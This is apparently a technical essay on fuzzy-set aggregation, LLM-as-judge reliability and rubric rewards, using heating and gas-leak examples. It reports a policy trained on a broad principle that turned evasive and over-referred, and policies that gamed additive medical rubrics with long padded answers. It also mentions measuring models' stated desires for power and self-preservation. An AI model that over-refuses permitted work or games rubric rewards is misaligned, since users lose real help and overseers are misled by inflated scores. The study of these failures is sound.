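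Asking the judge for a number, such as 0.7, looks closest to a fuzzy set. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) warns that asking for such scores directly often gives unreliable and inconsistent results. To score how strongly an answer favours some value on a scale from 0 to 6, the researchers first had a model describe a range of possible answers, from one that strongly opposes the value to one that strongly favours it. A model then matched each real answer to the closest description. This sensible method resembles a good examiner's use of sample scripts, and it ties each score to a description that a person can read.

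### Degrees of membership or confidence?

Two recent systems aim to combine language models with fuzzy sets, and both produce numbers between 0 and 1. Such a number could be a degree of membership or only the model's confidence in its verdict. More information should push confidence towards 0 or 1, but it should not change a degree of membership, because an answer can be half clear even to someone who has read all of it.

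In *LLM-as-a-Fuzzy-Judge*, Zheng, Turner and colleagues (2025) took 2,302 messages that medical students at the University of Cincinnati had written to practice patients simulated by a language model. Seven human judges rated each message for professionalism (unprofessional, borderline or appropriate), medical relevance (three levels), contextual distraction (four) and ethical behaviour (five). A message that called the patient an idiot, for example, was unprofessional and irrelevant but "mostly safe". When the judges disagreed, the researchers kept the most frequent label. They trained language models on 70 per cent of the messages and tested them on a separate 20 per cent. The best version, whose prompt also included worked examples, matched the human label for 82 to 84 per cent of messages, depending on the criterion.

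The result is a decent classifier with ordered labels, but it is hard to find a fuzzy set in it, because each message ends up with exactly one level per criterion. The decimals the system reports are confidences. For example, it put the message "Chest xray" in the least distracting class with a confidence of 0.99. Zheng and colleagues list this confidence as a measure of agreement with human judges, but it can't measure that, because a model can be very confident and still disagree with every judge.

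They could have calculated real degrees of membership from the individual labels before taking the majority. If four people call a message borderline and three call it unprofessional, the shares 0.57 and 0.43 are reasonable degrees of membership, by the same counting that Wagner and colleagues apply to intervals. Keeping only "borderline" makes that message look the same as one that all seven people called borderline.

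*Fuzzy Reasoning Chain (FRC)* (2025), from researchers at the telecoms company China Unicom and a Chinese university, comes closer. The system judges whether a text is positive or negative. A prompt tells a language model to find the emotional words, give each a degree for "positive" and another for "negative", take the highest degree in each part of the sentence, and combine the parts with weights. The two final degrees need not add up to 1, and this makes a real difference in the two examples its designers give:

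| Review | Probabilities (positive / negative) | Degrees (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|
| Wonderful film, terrible ending | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.905 / 0.905 |
| Rather plain plot, acceptable overall | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.425 / 0.425 |

In the first review, the opening clause is positive to degree 0.95 and the closing clause to degree 0.05. The weights for "positive" are also 0.95 and 0.05, so the total is $0.95\times0.95+0.05\times0.05=0.905$, and the same calculation gives 0.905 for "negative". The probabilities of "positive" and "negative" must sum to 1, so they can't distinguish a reviewer with two strong feelings from one with hardly any. That distinction would matter to a company whose goal is "reassuring but frank".

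The tests compared these degrees with probabilities that the same models gave after similar reasoning steps. On English tweets, one 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 0.87 with degrees and 0.81 with probabilities on F1, a standard measure of classification that runs from 0 to 1. When the researchers had another model, GPT-4o, make a text more or less positive, the DeepSeek model's degrees moved in the expected direction more often than its probabilities did (0.92 against 0.85). When GPT-4o rewrote whole sentences without changing the feeling, the degrees still moved by 0.18 on average, which on the curve for "warm" equals the difference between 19 °C and about 19.5 °C.

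None of this compares the model's degrees with people's. The labels only mark a text as positive, negative or neutral, so a system could do well on them while giving 0.9 to texts that readers would put at 0.6. The prompt also calls the membership degrees "probabilities" at one point, which may lead a model to confuse the two. The numbers behave like degrees in that both can be high at once, but we don't yet know whether they are the right degrees.

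The distinction between confidence and degree matters when the judge's number is used as a reward. A judge may be 98 per cent sure that an answer is only borderline polite. If that 0.98 were treated as the degree of politeness, the borderline answer would be rewarded almost as highly as a perfect one. Kundu and colleagues are more careful. They treat their probabilities as confidence about which of two answers is better, and train the preference model to reproduce that uncertainty.

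### Do models and people mean the same thing by a word?

Probability phrases are a convenient place to check, because each phrase stands for a number and researchers have asked people about them for decades. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), a study of how language models diverge from people in expressing uncertainty, pools several earlier surveys into a human benchmark:

| Phrase | Average probability people assign |
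|---|---|
| very likely | 0.853 |
| somewhat likely | 0.590 |
| somewhat unlikely | 0.310 |
| quite unlikely | 0.245 |
| unlikely | 0.198 |
| very unlikely | 0.116 |

Adding "very" moves a phrase towards the extremes, as one would expect, but on average respondents rated "quite unlikely" as more probable than "unlikely". The gap is small and the averages mix different groups of respondents, so it may mean little. Still, an engineer who assumed that "quite" always strengthens a word would put these two phrases in the wrong order.

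An average also doesn't show how much people disagree. In one of the surveys behind the benchmark, the middle half of the answers for "likely" ran from 0.55 to 0.85. A model that answers 0.70 matches the average well, even though half the respondents gave a number below 0.55 or above 0.85.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compares several models with a benchmark drawn from twenty human studies. Every model varied most on "possible", a word whose meaning people have never agreed on either. Most models were consistent when they translated words into numbers and back again, but in a few the two directions matched no better than chance. Asking for an explanation with each number made each model's answers more consistent, but it also moved the models further apart from one another. So a judge that explains itself and gives the same verdict every time may only be applying its own reading of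 the word more consistently.

"Helpful" is harder to check than a probability phrase because it has no number behind it, so a judge's verdicts can only be compared with people's. Shan and Shao cite work from 2024 in which the rank correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's was 0.3 to 0.4, where 1 would mean identical rankings, even though the rubric described each level of performance. The medical judge agreed with people far more often, but it had trained on about 1,600 human-labelled messages from the same setting. Training on local examples probably explains much of the difference, and a company that wants a judge to apply its own meaning of "urgent" will probably need to supply examples.

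### When judges read the same rules differently

AI companies also write long documents, called constitutions or model specifications, about how their models should behave. Zhang and colleagues tested how much these documents leave open. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models express in real conversations, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a manager with a board meeting in thirty minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. Adding versions in which the user already favours one of the values brought the total to over 410,000 requests.

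Twelve leading models of the time, from four companies, answered them. Zhang and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 6 on both values and measured disagreement by the standard deviation across models. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases. Much of that divergence may be deliberate, because the companies want different things from their models. A comparison of five OpenAI models is more informative, because they all follow one published specification.

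Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) each received the full specification and decided whether answers from these five models complied. A majority of judges faulted all five answers in 0.7 per cent of cases where the models disagreed least, and in 9.7 per cent where the models disagreed most. When every available answer breaks a rule, the rules may be at fault. Some of them do conflict. For example, assuming that a user means well favours answering a risky question, while avoiding harm favours refusing it.

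The judges also disagreed. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet faulted 48.1 per cent, o3 35.5 per cent and Gemini 36.5 per cent. Each pair of judges agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of answers. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.42. If an answer counts as faulty when any one judge faults it, the 9.7 per cent above becomes 49.4 per cent, so the verdict can depend more on the choice of judge than on the answer.

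Zhang and colleagues read the disagreements and found that most came from different interpretations and few from plain mistakes. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one that contained nothing false. o3 judged the response factual, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two established theories broke the rule on factual accuracy. In another case, a user asked for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust to be rewritten in modern slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini approved of the refusal, citing a passage that lets an assistant push back politely. Claude 4 Sonnet objected because users are allowed to have their own material rewritten. No judge was consistently strict, so subtracting a fixed amount for strictness would not make the judges agree.

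People would argue about these cases too, and Zhang and colleagues chose them for their difficulty, so the percentages don't carry over to ordinary requests. They do show that capable models can read a detailed document in full and still disagree about what it means. Even when the judges agree, their verdicts can miss differences in quality. All five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, and the judges correctly rated every answer compliant, although some offered other ways to stay safe and others offered nothing.

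### One broad principle or many specific ones

If detail doesn't remove the ambiguity, perhaps a designer could write a single sentence instead. In 2023, Kundu and colleagues tried this with nine slightly different wordings of the principle "do what's best for humanity", and compared it with principles aimed at five specific traits, such as a stated desire for power or for self-preservation.

The broad principle did almost as well as the specific ones at steering a preference model away from most of these traits. It was weakest on insistence on a personal identity, where the model preferred the harmless answer nearly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This is understandable, because it isn't obvious how humanity benefits if a chatbot denies having an identity. The broad principle also worked only in the largest of five model sizes, with 175 billion parameters. The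 resulting preference model was better at spotting ordinary harmful answers than one trained on human feedback about helpfulness and harm.

A policy trained on the broad principle, with no separate data on helpfulness, became evasive after about 250 steps and referred people to human experts for all sorts of questions. An automatic scorer that looked only for harm rated it the least harmful of three policies. Crowdworkers had instructions to mark down evasive answers, and by the end of training they rated it worse than the other two. The principle didn't specify whether being "harmless" includes being of some use, so it didn't settle whether this policy was the safest.

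These experiments measured models' answers about power and survival, mostly in multiple-choice questions and short conversations, so they are weak evidence of how a system would act. Kundu and colleagues also acknowledge that a short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI alignment with legal interpretation, adds that the model fills in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data, which may represent some perspectives much better than others, and that the resulting bias is hard to detect before release.

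*C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows each principle in it. A designer can add a principle and see the model improve overall without knowing whether that principle had any effect.

Newer work suggests that how detailed a rubric should be depends on the judge. Shan and Shao report that smaller judges may need more precise rubrics, while coarser wording can be enough for larger ones, which fits the size effect Kundu and colleagues found. They also describe a system whose rubrics became more exact during training, going from "Ensure mathematical accuracy" to stating that the answer is 144. That works when a person or model can supply the correct answer. Yu and colleagues warn that their own rubrics, which other models write, can become the bottleneck when they omit important steps.

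This suggests that the gas company should write down the decisions it has already made, such as putting leaving the house before opening the windows, and keep "safe" as a broad criterion for messages nobody foresaw. A strong judge will often apply "safe" sensibly. If the company cares which sensible reading the judge uses, it has to choose one itself, and a few dozen examples that it has labelled would show whether the judge applies that reading.

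## Combining several verbal goals into one score

When the gas company trained its policy, the answer that discussed the heating bill first and the gas leak last earned a reward of 0.67. The judge correctly gave it 0 for the order of the advice and full marks for the phone number and clear wording, but in a plain average the two full marks made up for most of the failure. Another way of combining the same three verdicts would have given the answer a reward of 0.

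Researchers call this step aggregation. The heating goal needs it too, because the household asked for a comfortably warm room *and* low energy use, and there are several ways to express that "and" mathematically.

### Bellman and Zadeh's rule

In ordinary optimisation, a goal is a quantity to push as high as possible, and a constraint is a limit that each option either respects or breaks. Bellman and Zadeh dropped this distinction. They treated goals and constraints alike as fuzzy sets over the available options. They then defined the decision as the intersection of all these sets, which means that an option's degree in the decision $D$ is the smallest of its degrees in the goals $G$ and constraints $C$:

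$$
\mu_D(x)=\min\{\mu_{G_1}(x),\dots,\mu_{G_n}(x),\ \mu_{C_1}(x),\dots,\mu_{C_m}(x)\}
$$

The decision is itself a fuzzy set, to which most options belong partly. Since a machine has to do one thing, it picks an option with the highest degree in $D$, which Bellman and Zadeh called a maximising decision. One of Bellman and Zadeh's examples has ten options, two goals and two constraints:

| Option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
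|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Constraint 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Constraint 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Decision** | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | **0.8** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

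Option 5 ranks first in only one of the four rows. It wins because its lowest degree is 0.8, and every other option falls below 0.8 on at least one goal.

Taking the minimum makes sense for goals that act as limits. If a bridge is "strong enough" to degree 0, it doesn't matter how cheap or handsome it is. *Refinements of the maximin approach to decision-making in fuzzy environment* calls the rule natural when the fuzzy sets are flexible constraints that cannot compensate for one another. The minimum allows no compensation, which means that success on other goals cannot make up for failure on one. It is less obvious that a household would want this rule for warmth and energy use, since people trade one for the other all winter.

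### Four readings of "and"

Orlovski (1983), in *Problems of Decision-Making with Fuzzy Information*, advises analysts to choose an operation whose meaning fits the situation. At least four operations are common candidates for "and". Let $a$ be the degree to which the room is comfortably warm and $b$ the degree to which the heater uses little energy.

The minimum takes the smaller of $a$ and $b$. The product multiplies them, so a shortfall on one goal also reduces the credit for the other. The Łukasiewicz rule, named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, starts from 1 and subtracts the shortfall on each goal, stopping at 0. The weighted mean multiplies each score by its goal's share of the total importance, then adds the results.

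Suppose that on a winter day the controller can choose between three settings, and the curves for "comfortably warm" and "little energy" give them these degrees:

| | 18 °C, 10 kWh | 19 °C, 14 kWh | 20 °C, 18 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortably warm, $a$ | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Little energy, $b$ | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Minimum, $\min(a,b)$ | 0.33 | **0.67** | 0.60 |
| Product, $ab$ | 0.33 | 0.53 | **0.60** |
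| Łukasiewicz, $\max(0,\,a+b-1)$ | 0.33 | 0.47 | **0.60** |
| Equal mean, $(a+b)/2$ | 0.67 | 0.73 | **0.80** |

Every row uses the same curves and measurements, but the best temperature is 19 °C under the minimum and 20 °C under the other rules. Going from 19 to 20 °C raises the degree of warmth by 0.33 and lowers the degree for energy by 0.20. This increases the combined score under the product, the Łukasiewicz rule and the mean. It decreases the score under the minimum, because the worse of the two degrees falls from 0.67 to 0.60. The engineer can't tell from the household's instruction which rule the household meant.

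No choice of weights makes 19 °C score higher than both other settings under the mean. Each step up in the table gains the same amount of warmth and loses the same amount of economy, so the three settings lie on a straight line. When the weight on economy is below 0.625, 20 °C scores highest. Above 0.625, 18 °C does, and at exactly 0.625 all three settings tie at 0.75.

Other rules fall between these four. *A generalized approach to fuzzy optimization* (1994) makes the strictness of "and" adjustable, with Bellman and Zadeh's rule as a special case. This gives the designer more choice, but someone still has to set the strictness, and the word "and" doesn't determine how strict it should be.

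### How each rule fails

The mean's weakness is that a high score on one goal can compensate for complete failure on another. If the heater never comes on during a cold day, the room stays below 17 °C and uses no electricity, so the degree of satisfaction is 0 for temperature and 1 for electricity use. The equally weighted mean is 0.5, the same as for a room at 18.5 °C on 20 kWh. The minimum and the product both give the unheated room 0 and the other room a positive score.

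The Łukasiewicz rule gives 0 to both, because two half-met goals are enough to bring the score down to 0. The rule becomes harsher as goals are added. An option that meets ten goals to degree 0.9 each scores 0.9 under the minimum or the mean, 0.35 under the product and 0 under the Łukasiewicz rule. When a controller ranks options by this rule, many will therefore tie at 0, including some quite good ones.

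A less familiar problem arises when someone states the same goal twice. Suppose a member of the household adds "keep the electricity bill low", and the engineer gives it the same curve as "use little energy". The minimum still gives 19 °C, because repeating a number does not change which number is smallest. The product's result moves from 20 to 19 °C. The result of the equal mean of the three degrees moves from 20 to 18 °C, because energy now has two thirds of the weight, although nobody decided that it should count twice as much as warmth.

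The minimum has the opposite defect, because it ignores every degree except the worst. An option with degrees (0.5, 0.5) ties with one at (0.5, 0.9), although the second is better on one goal and equal on the other. *Refinements of the maximin approach to decision-making in fuzzy environment* calls the minimum's ranking very coarse and gives two ways to break such ties.

One way is to set aside every goal on which the two options score the same and compare their worst remaining degrees. In the example, this leaves 0.5 against 0.9, so the second option wins. The other way, often called leximin, compares the options' worst degrees, then their next-worst if those are equal, and so on. Leximin breaks more ties. Suppose one option has 0.5 for warmth and 0.9 for energy, and another has 0.7 for warmth and 0.5 for energy. They differ on both goals, so the first method sets nothing aside and leaves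 them tied at 0.5. Leximin goes on to compare 0.9 with 0.7 and picks the first option.

Like the minimum, leximin protects the worst-off goal, but it also ranks an option higher when any other goal improves and none gets worse. However, it produces only a ranking, and when goals are scored on a continuous scale, no formula can assign each option a single number that preserves every comparison. A controller choosing among three settings needs only the ranking. A training algorithm that expects a numerical reward cannot use leximin directly, although the designer could use each answer's rank within its group as the reward.

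### When "most" of the goals will do

A designer may not need every goal met. In 1988 Ronald Yager, an American researcher on fuzzy sets, proposed the ordered weighted average for requests such as "satisfy most of these goals". It sorts the degrees from best to worst, $b_1\ge b_2\ge\dots\ge b_n$, and attaches the weights to positions in that order instead of to particular goals:

$$
F=\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,b_j,\qquad w_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_j=1
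$$

Putting all the weight on the last position gives the minimum, and equal weights give the ordinary mean. To get "most", the designer draws a curve $Q$ showing how well each share of goals met fits the word, and sets $w_j=Q(j/n)-Q((j-1)/n)$. If 30 per cent of the goals does not count as "most" at all, 80 per cent fully counts, and $Q$ rises in a straight line between them, the weights for five goals are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.

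The last weight is 0, so the rule ignores the goal on which the option scores lowest. That may suit a holiday search, where a hotel can be excellent without a pool, but it would be dangerous for the gas company. An answer might score 0 for putting the urgent advice first, 1 for the right number, 1 for honesty, 0.9 for clarity and 0.8 for politeness. "Most goals" would give it $0.2\times1+0.4\times0.9+0.4\times0.8=0.88$, higher than the mean of 0.74. The formula matches the meaning of "most", but "most" is the wrong word for a list that includes a goal on which lives depend.

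### Gates in front of an average

Developers who train language models on rubrics mostly use the weighted mean. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) calls it the default and notes that equal weights may not give criteria equal influence, even when the judge gets every verdict right. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to polite answers and 0.1 to rude ones, and 0.6 to honest answers and 0.4 to dishonest ones. With equal weights, politeness then affects the total four times as much as honesty. Converting every score to yes or no removes the imbalance but creates many ties.

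A plain checklist also ignores how criteria depend on one another, as *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) points out. The right emergency number does little good in an answer that never tells the customer to phone it, but a weighted sum still gives credit for it. The paper links the criteria for each question in a graph, so that credit for one can depend on another.

Yu and colleagues use a simpler method for their picture questions. They label some criteria essential and compute the weighted sum, but set the score to zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out banking tasks, similarly sets the reward to zero if the agent fails any mandatory requirement.

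In the gas company example, suppose the urgent advice and the phone number are the essential criteria. The gate then changes the four rewards from 1, 0.83, 0.67 and 0.17 to 1, 0.83, 0 and 0. The dangerous third answer's reward previously equalled the group's average, so training did not push its probability up or down. Now its $A_i$ is −0.99, and training makes such answers less likely. But the third answer now gets the same reward as the fourth, which also had the wrong phone number. If a weak policy produced only answers like these two, it would learn nothing from the difference between them.

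The gate requires every essential criterion to be met and averages the rest, which is probably close to what most people want from an emergency adviser. It works only if someone has marked the right criteria as essential.

### ProRubric

The most direct evidence that compensation harms a trained system comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). Its researchers trained small language models to answer medical questions, with a reward of the standard additive kind:

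$$
R=\text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)
$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if not, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight, which is negative if the criterion describes behaviour to avoid. The clip keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Their argument about incentives depends only on this formula. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy meets criterion $i$. Without the clip, the expected reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so a given increase in $p_i$ adds a fixed amount of reward, however hard criterion $i$ is to meet. Deciding correctly whether a patient needs an ambulance may add no more reward than reminding them to drink water. The decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong, while the reminder is very easy. Maximising expected reward therefore gives the decision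 no priority and favours adding easy items such as reminders. The researchers note that this argument concerns the objective and does not prove what a training algorithm will find.

Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria for each question into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical protocol. A group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it, and the reward is the weighted mean over the groups. If the criteria were independent, the rate of payment for a small improvement on one criterion would be

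$$
\frac{\text{weight of its group}}{\text{weight of all groups}}\times\Pr(\text{the answer meets every other criterion in the group})
$$

Suppose a group has three criteria, and the policy gets the ambulance decision right 20 per cent of the time and each of two easy reminders right 90 per cent of the time. Raising the success rate on the decision increases the expected reward at a rate of $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ of the group's share, while raising it on a reminder does so at only $0.2\times0.9=0.18$. An additive reward with equal weights would make the rate one third for all three.

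A language model does the grouping once, before training, and rewrites each group as a short description. It also adds a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care. An answer that meets this condition fails the whole group, whatever else it contains. The judge then returns one verdict per group.

The researchers tested the incentive before training anything. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them in ways that resembled what trained policies do, and recorded how each reward changed, in points out of 100:

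| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase, same meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The last row indicates the noise, since a paraphrase should not change the score. Under the weighted sum, deleting the key advice lowers the score by less than this noise, and adding a medical term raises it by several times more, so an answer that did both would score higher. Grouping the criteria removes the gain from the medical term, and the failure clauses add a large penalty for the needless test. But even ProRubric deducts only 2.2 points for deleting the advice the patient most needed, so none of these rewards was very sensitive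 to its absence.

The researchers then trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 for 300 steps, with eight answers per question and three repetitions of each run. They used the same judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for two measures. *Rubric coverage* is the score on HealthBench, a public test of medical advice, under criteria written for each question. Training aims to raise this sort of score. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

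| Model | Rubric coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by about five points but cut appropriateness by more than half. The resulting policy answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the parent from seeking care. The ProRubric policy's answer was about half as long and met both criteria.

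Neither shortening the answers by 42 per cent nor giving the critical criteria larger weights helped much. The second experiment also removed the weight from duplicates, which made up 11.3 per cent of the criteria, so duplication alone doesn't explain the failure. It did help to stop scoring each criterion separately and adding up the results.

The results don't show that a strict "and" beats an average. Asking the judge to read the whole list and give one score from 1 to 10 worked as well as ProRubric, and so did a version that gave each group partial credit. The researchers say they are not claiming that hard conjunction is the better operator. The experiment also can't be used to choose between the minimum, the product and the Łukasiewicz rule, because these differ only on intermediate degrees. With yes-or-no verdicts, all three give 1 when every criterion holds and 0 otherwise.

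ProRubric also leaves the policy well below the untrained model on appropriateness, 36.8 against 54.1. The untrained model isn't simply better, since the researchers describe its answers as conservative and missing most of what the rubrics require. But they attribute the gap to the reward still being summed across groups. One training question comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric sorts its 32 criteria into four groups: recognising the emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), the expected tests (36) and plain communication (20). An answer that failed to send this person to hospital but passed the other three groups would still earn 174 of 233 points, or 0.75, which is more than the answer that left the leak until last scored under the gas company's average.

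Language models assigned all these scores. On HealthBench's own test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' verdicts nearly as well as the average physician did, but a second judge put the fall in appropriateness under the weighted sum at 8 points instead of 28. The direction of the result therefore seems reliable, though its size seems uncertain. On a separate set of four general criteria, the effect of training on the weighted sum also varied by subject. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. When the task is to survey everything known about a question, a reward for each extra item is close to what the user wants, and on a test of that kind ProRubric did slightly worse than the weighted sum.

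*From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, varied only the weights and hierarchy used to add up the verdicts, and found no consistent improvement in how well rubrics evaluate answers. It concludes that the design of the criteria matters more. The two findings seem to conflict but are compatible. Most answers from a model that wasn't trained on the rubric are either good in many respects or bad in many respects, so any sensible rule for adding up the verdicts ranks them similarly. Training pushes a policy towards the unusual answers on which the rules disagree. A designer who tests a rule only on a fixed collection of answers could therefore easily conclude that the choice of rule doesn't matter.

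### Do concepts combine by fixed rules?

All the formulas so far assume that the degree of "A and B" depends only on the degree of A and the degree of B. In 1981 the cognitive scientists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued that this assumption doesn't describe how people think. An apple with stripes is an odd apple, so it belongs to "apple" only to a middling degree, yet it may be a perfect example of a "striped apple". The minimum, the product and the Łukasiewicz rule can't produce this result, because they never give a combination a higher degree than either of its parts.

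They also objected that a contradiction such as "an apple that is not an apple" should get degree 0 for every object. The usual rule for "not" subtracts the degree from 1, so if "and" takes the minimum, something that is an apple to degree 0.5 is also "an apple and not an apple" to degree 0.5. Orlovski accepts this and interprets the overlap between a fuzzy set and its opposite as the blurred boundary between them. That is a fair description of borderline cases, but it is awkward for a goal. A controller told to make the room warm and not warm would settle at 18.5 °C and report a score of 0.5, the same score it would report for half-achieving a sensible goal. The Łukasiewicz rule gives 0 at every temperature, which at least alerts the engineer that something is wrong.

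The striped apple example is a smaller problem for goals than for psychology, because it concerns degrees of similarity, whereas a goal needs degrees of preference. "Warm and cheap" sets two separate requirements for the same day, and a household would find it strange if a day met both together better than it met either one alone.

The deeper point still holds, though, because demands can interact. A temperature of 23 °C may be comfortable in dry air, and high humidity may be tolerable in a cool room, but the two together are unpleasant. No fixed formula can capture this from separate scores for temperature and humidity, because a cool, humid room that nobody minds could have the same two scores. The engineer has to ask residents about combinations of temperature and humidity and draw a single surface for "comfortable". For goals that no instrument can measure, the equivalent is to have the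 judge assess related criteria together. This may be part of why a single score for the whole list did so well in the medical experiment, although nobody has tested that explanation.

### Do different values share a scale?

Another objection is that the degrees assigned to different goals may not be comparable, even if they all lie between 0 and 1. Comparing or adding warmth at 0.67 and economy at 0.80 makes sense only if a given degree stands for the same amount of satisfaction on both scales.

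The minimum requires less information than the mean. Fortemps and Pirlot (2004), in *Conjoint axiomatization of Min, DiscriMin and LexiMin*, note that people can often supply only an order of preference, and they work out the conditions that characterise the minimum and its refinements as rules for such information. If an engineer squares the degrees on both heating curves, 19 °C still has the highest minimum because the order of the degrees is unchanged. The mean could favour a different setting. But the minimum still requires degrees on the two curves to be comparable. If the engineer squares only the degrees for warmth, the minimum at 19 °C drops to 0.44 and 20 °C becomes the best setting.

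People can judge how the two scales should line up. On the current curves, 19 °C scores the same for warmth as 16.7 kWh does for energy. The engineer can ask the household whether a day at 19 °C disappoints them about as much as a day on 16.7 kWh, and redraw one of the curves if it doesn't. The resulting scale applies only to this household and this choice, which is enough for the controller.

The philosopher Ruth Chang has an argument that some choices would defeat this procedure. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she holds that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good, a relation she calls parity. Suppose the household can't choose between 20 °C using 18 kWh and 18 °C using 10 kWh. If the two were exactly equal in value, any small improvement to one would settle the choice. Cutting the warmer day's use to 17 kWh is an improvement, since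 the household certainly prefers 17 kWh to 18 at the same temperature, but quite possibly it still couldn't choose. In that case, the original options were not equal.

No single score can represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If the two original options score the same, the improved one must score higher than the other, but the household says it doesn't prefer it. A sceptic may reply that the household is just unsure of its preferences and would settle on a ranking if it thought for longer. That is hard to rule out for heating, but less convincing for a choice between honesty and kindness, because people who have thought about it all their lives still find some cases hard.

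A machine still has to act, so the score will determine which of the two options it takes. The designer should treat that choice as a policy somebody adopted, not as a measurement of which option was better. A heating controller could show the household both settings and let them decide, since the question might come up once a week. But each of the medical training runs scored more than 150,000 answers, far too many to refer the hard cases to a person, so whoever sets the weights has to settle most of these trade-offs before training starts.

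## What an optimiser does with a fuzzy goal

Once someone has drawn the curves and chosen a rule for "and", a machine can start raising the score. A person who asks for a warm room doesn't want the hottest room possible. Whether a fuzzy goal makes the machine behave more moderately than a numerical one depends on the shape of the curves and on how the machine searches, and in the simplest case the fuzziness makes no difference.

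### The same order gives the same choice

Ordinary optimisation starts from a performance function, which gives each option a number. Bellman and Zadeh remarked that the membership function of a fuzzy goal serves the same purpose. Both functions rank the options, and an engineer can turn a performance function into a membership function by rescaling it to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose $u(x)$ is the numerical performance of option $x$, and the engineer turns it into a degree with a curve $f$ that always rises:

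$$
\mu(x)=f(u(x)),\qquad u(x)>u(y)\;\Longleftrightarrow\;f(u(x))>f(u(y))
$$

If the degree always rises with the number, both rank the options in the same order. Maier and colleagues rely on this when they treat minimising a loss $\mathcal{L}$ and maximising $\exp(-\mathcal{L})$ as one problem. In the boat race, the goal "hit many targets", with any rising curve for "many", would have favoured the same circling boat as the raw count.

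One of Bellman and Zadeh's own goals shows how little restraint a reasonable-looking curve can provide. They wanted a quantity $x$ to be "substantially larger than 10", and above 10 they used

$$
\mu_G(x)=\frac{1}{1+(x-10)^{-2}}
$$

The degree is 0.990 at $x=20$ and 0.9999 at $x=110$. Most people would say that both numbers are substantially larger than 10, and their degrees differ by less than 0.01. But an optimiser with no other goal considers only which degree is higher, so it ranks 110 above 20 and 1,000 above 110. The degree keeps rising towards 1 without reaching it, so no value of $x$ maximises it. If $x$ were the dose of a drug, the optimiser would always favour a larger dose, which could be dangerous.

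In Bellman and Zadeh's example, a constraint stops the climb. They also wanted $x$ to be "in the vicinity of 15":

$$
\mu_C(x)=\frac{1}{1+(x-15)^{4}}
$$

Taking the minimum of the two curves puts the best choice where the rising curve meets the falling one, near $x=15.43$, with a degree of 0.967. Taking their product instead puts it near $x=15.15$.

With two goals, the exact shape of each curve starts to matter. If the exponent in the first formula were $-1$ instead of $-2$, the curve would still always rise, so on its own it would rank the values of $x$ just as before. But the two curves would meet near 15.65, at a degree of 0.85. Nobody could say which exponent is right for the word "substantially", yet the choice helps determine the compromise.

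### Gambles

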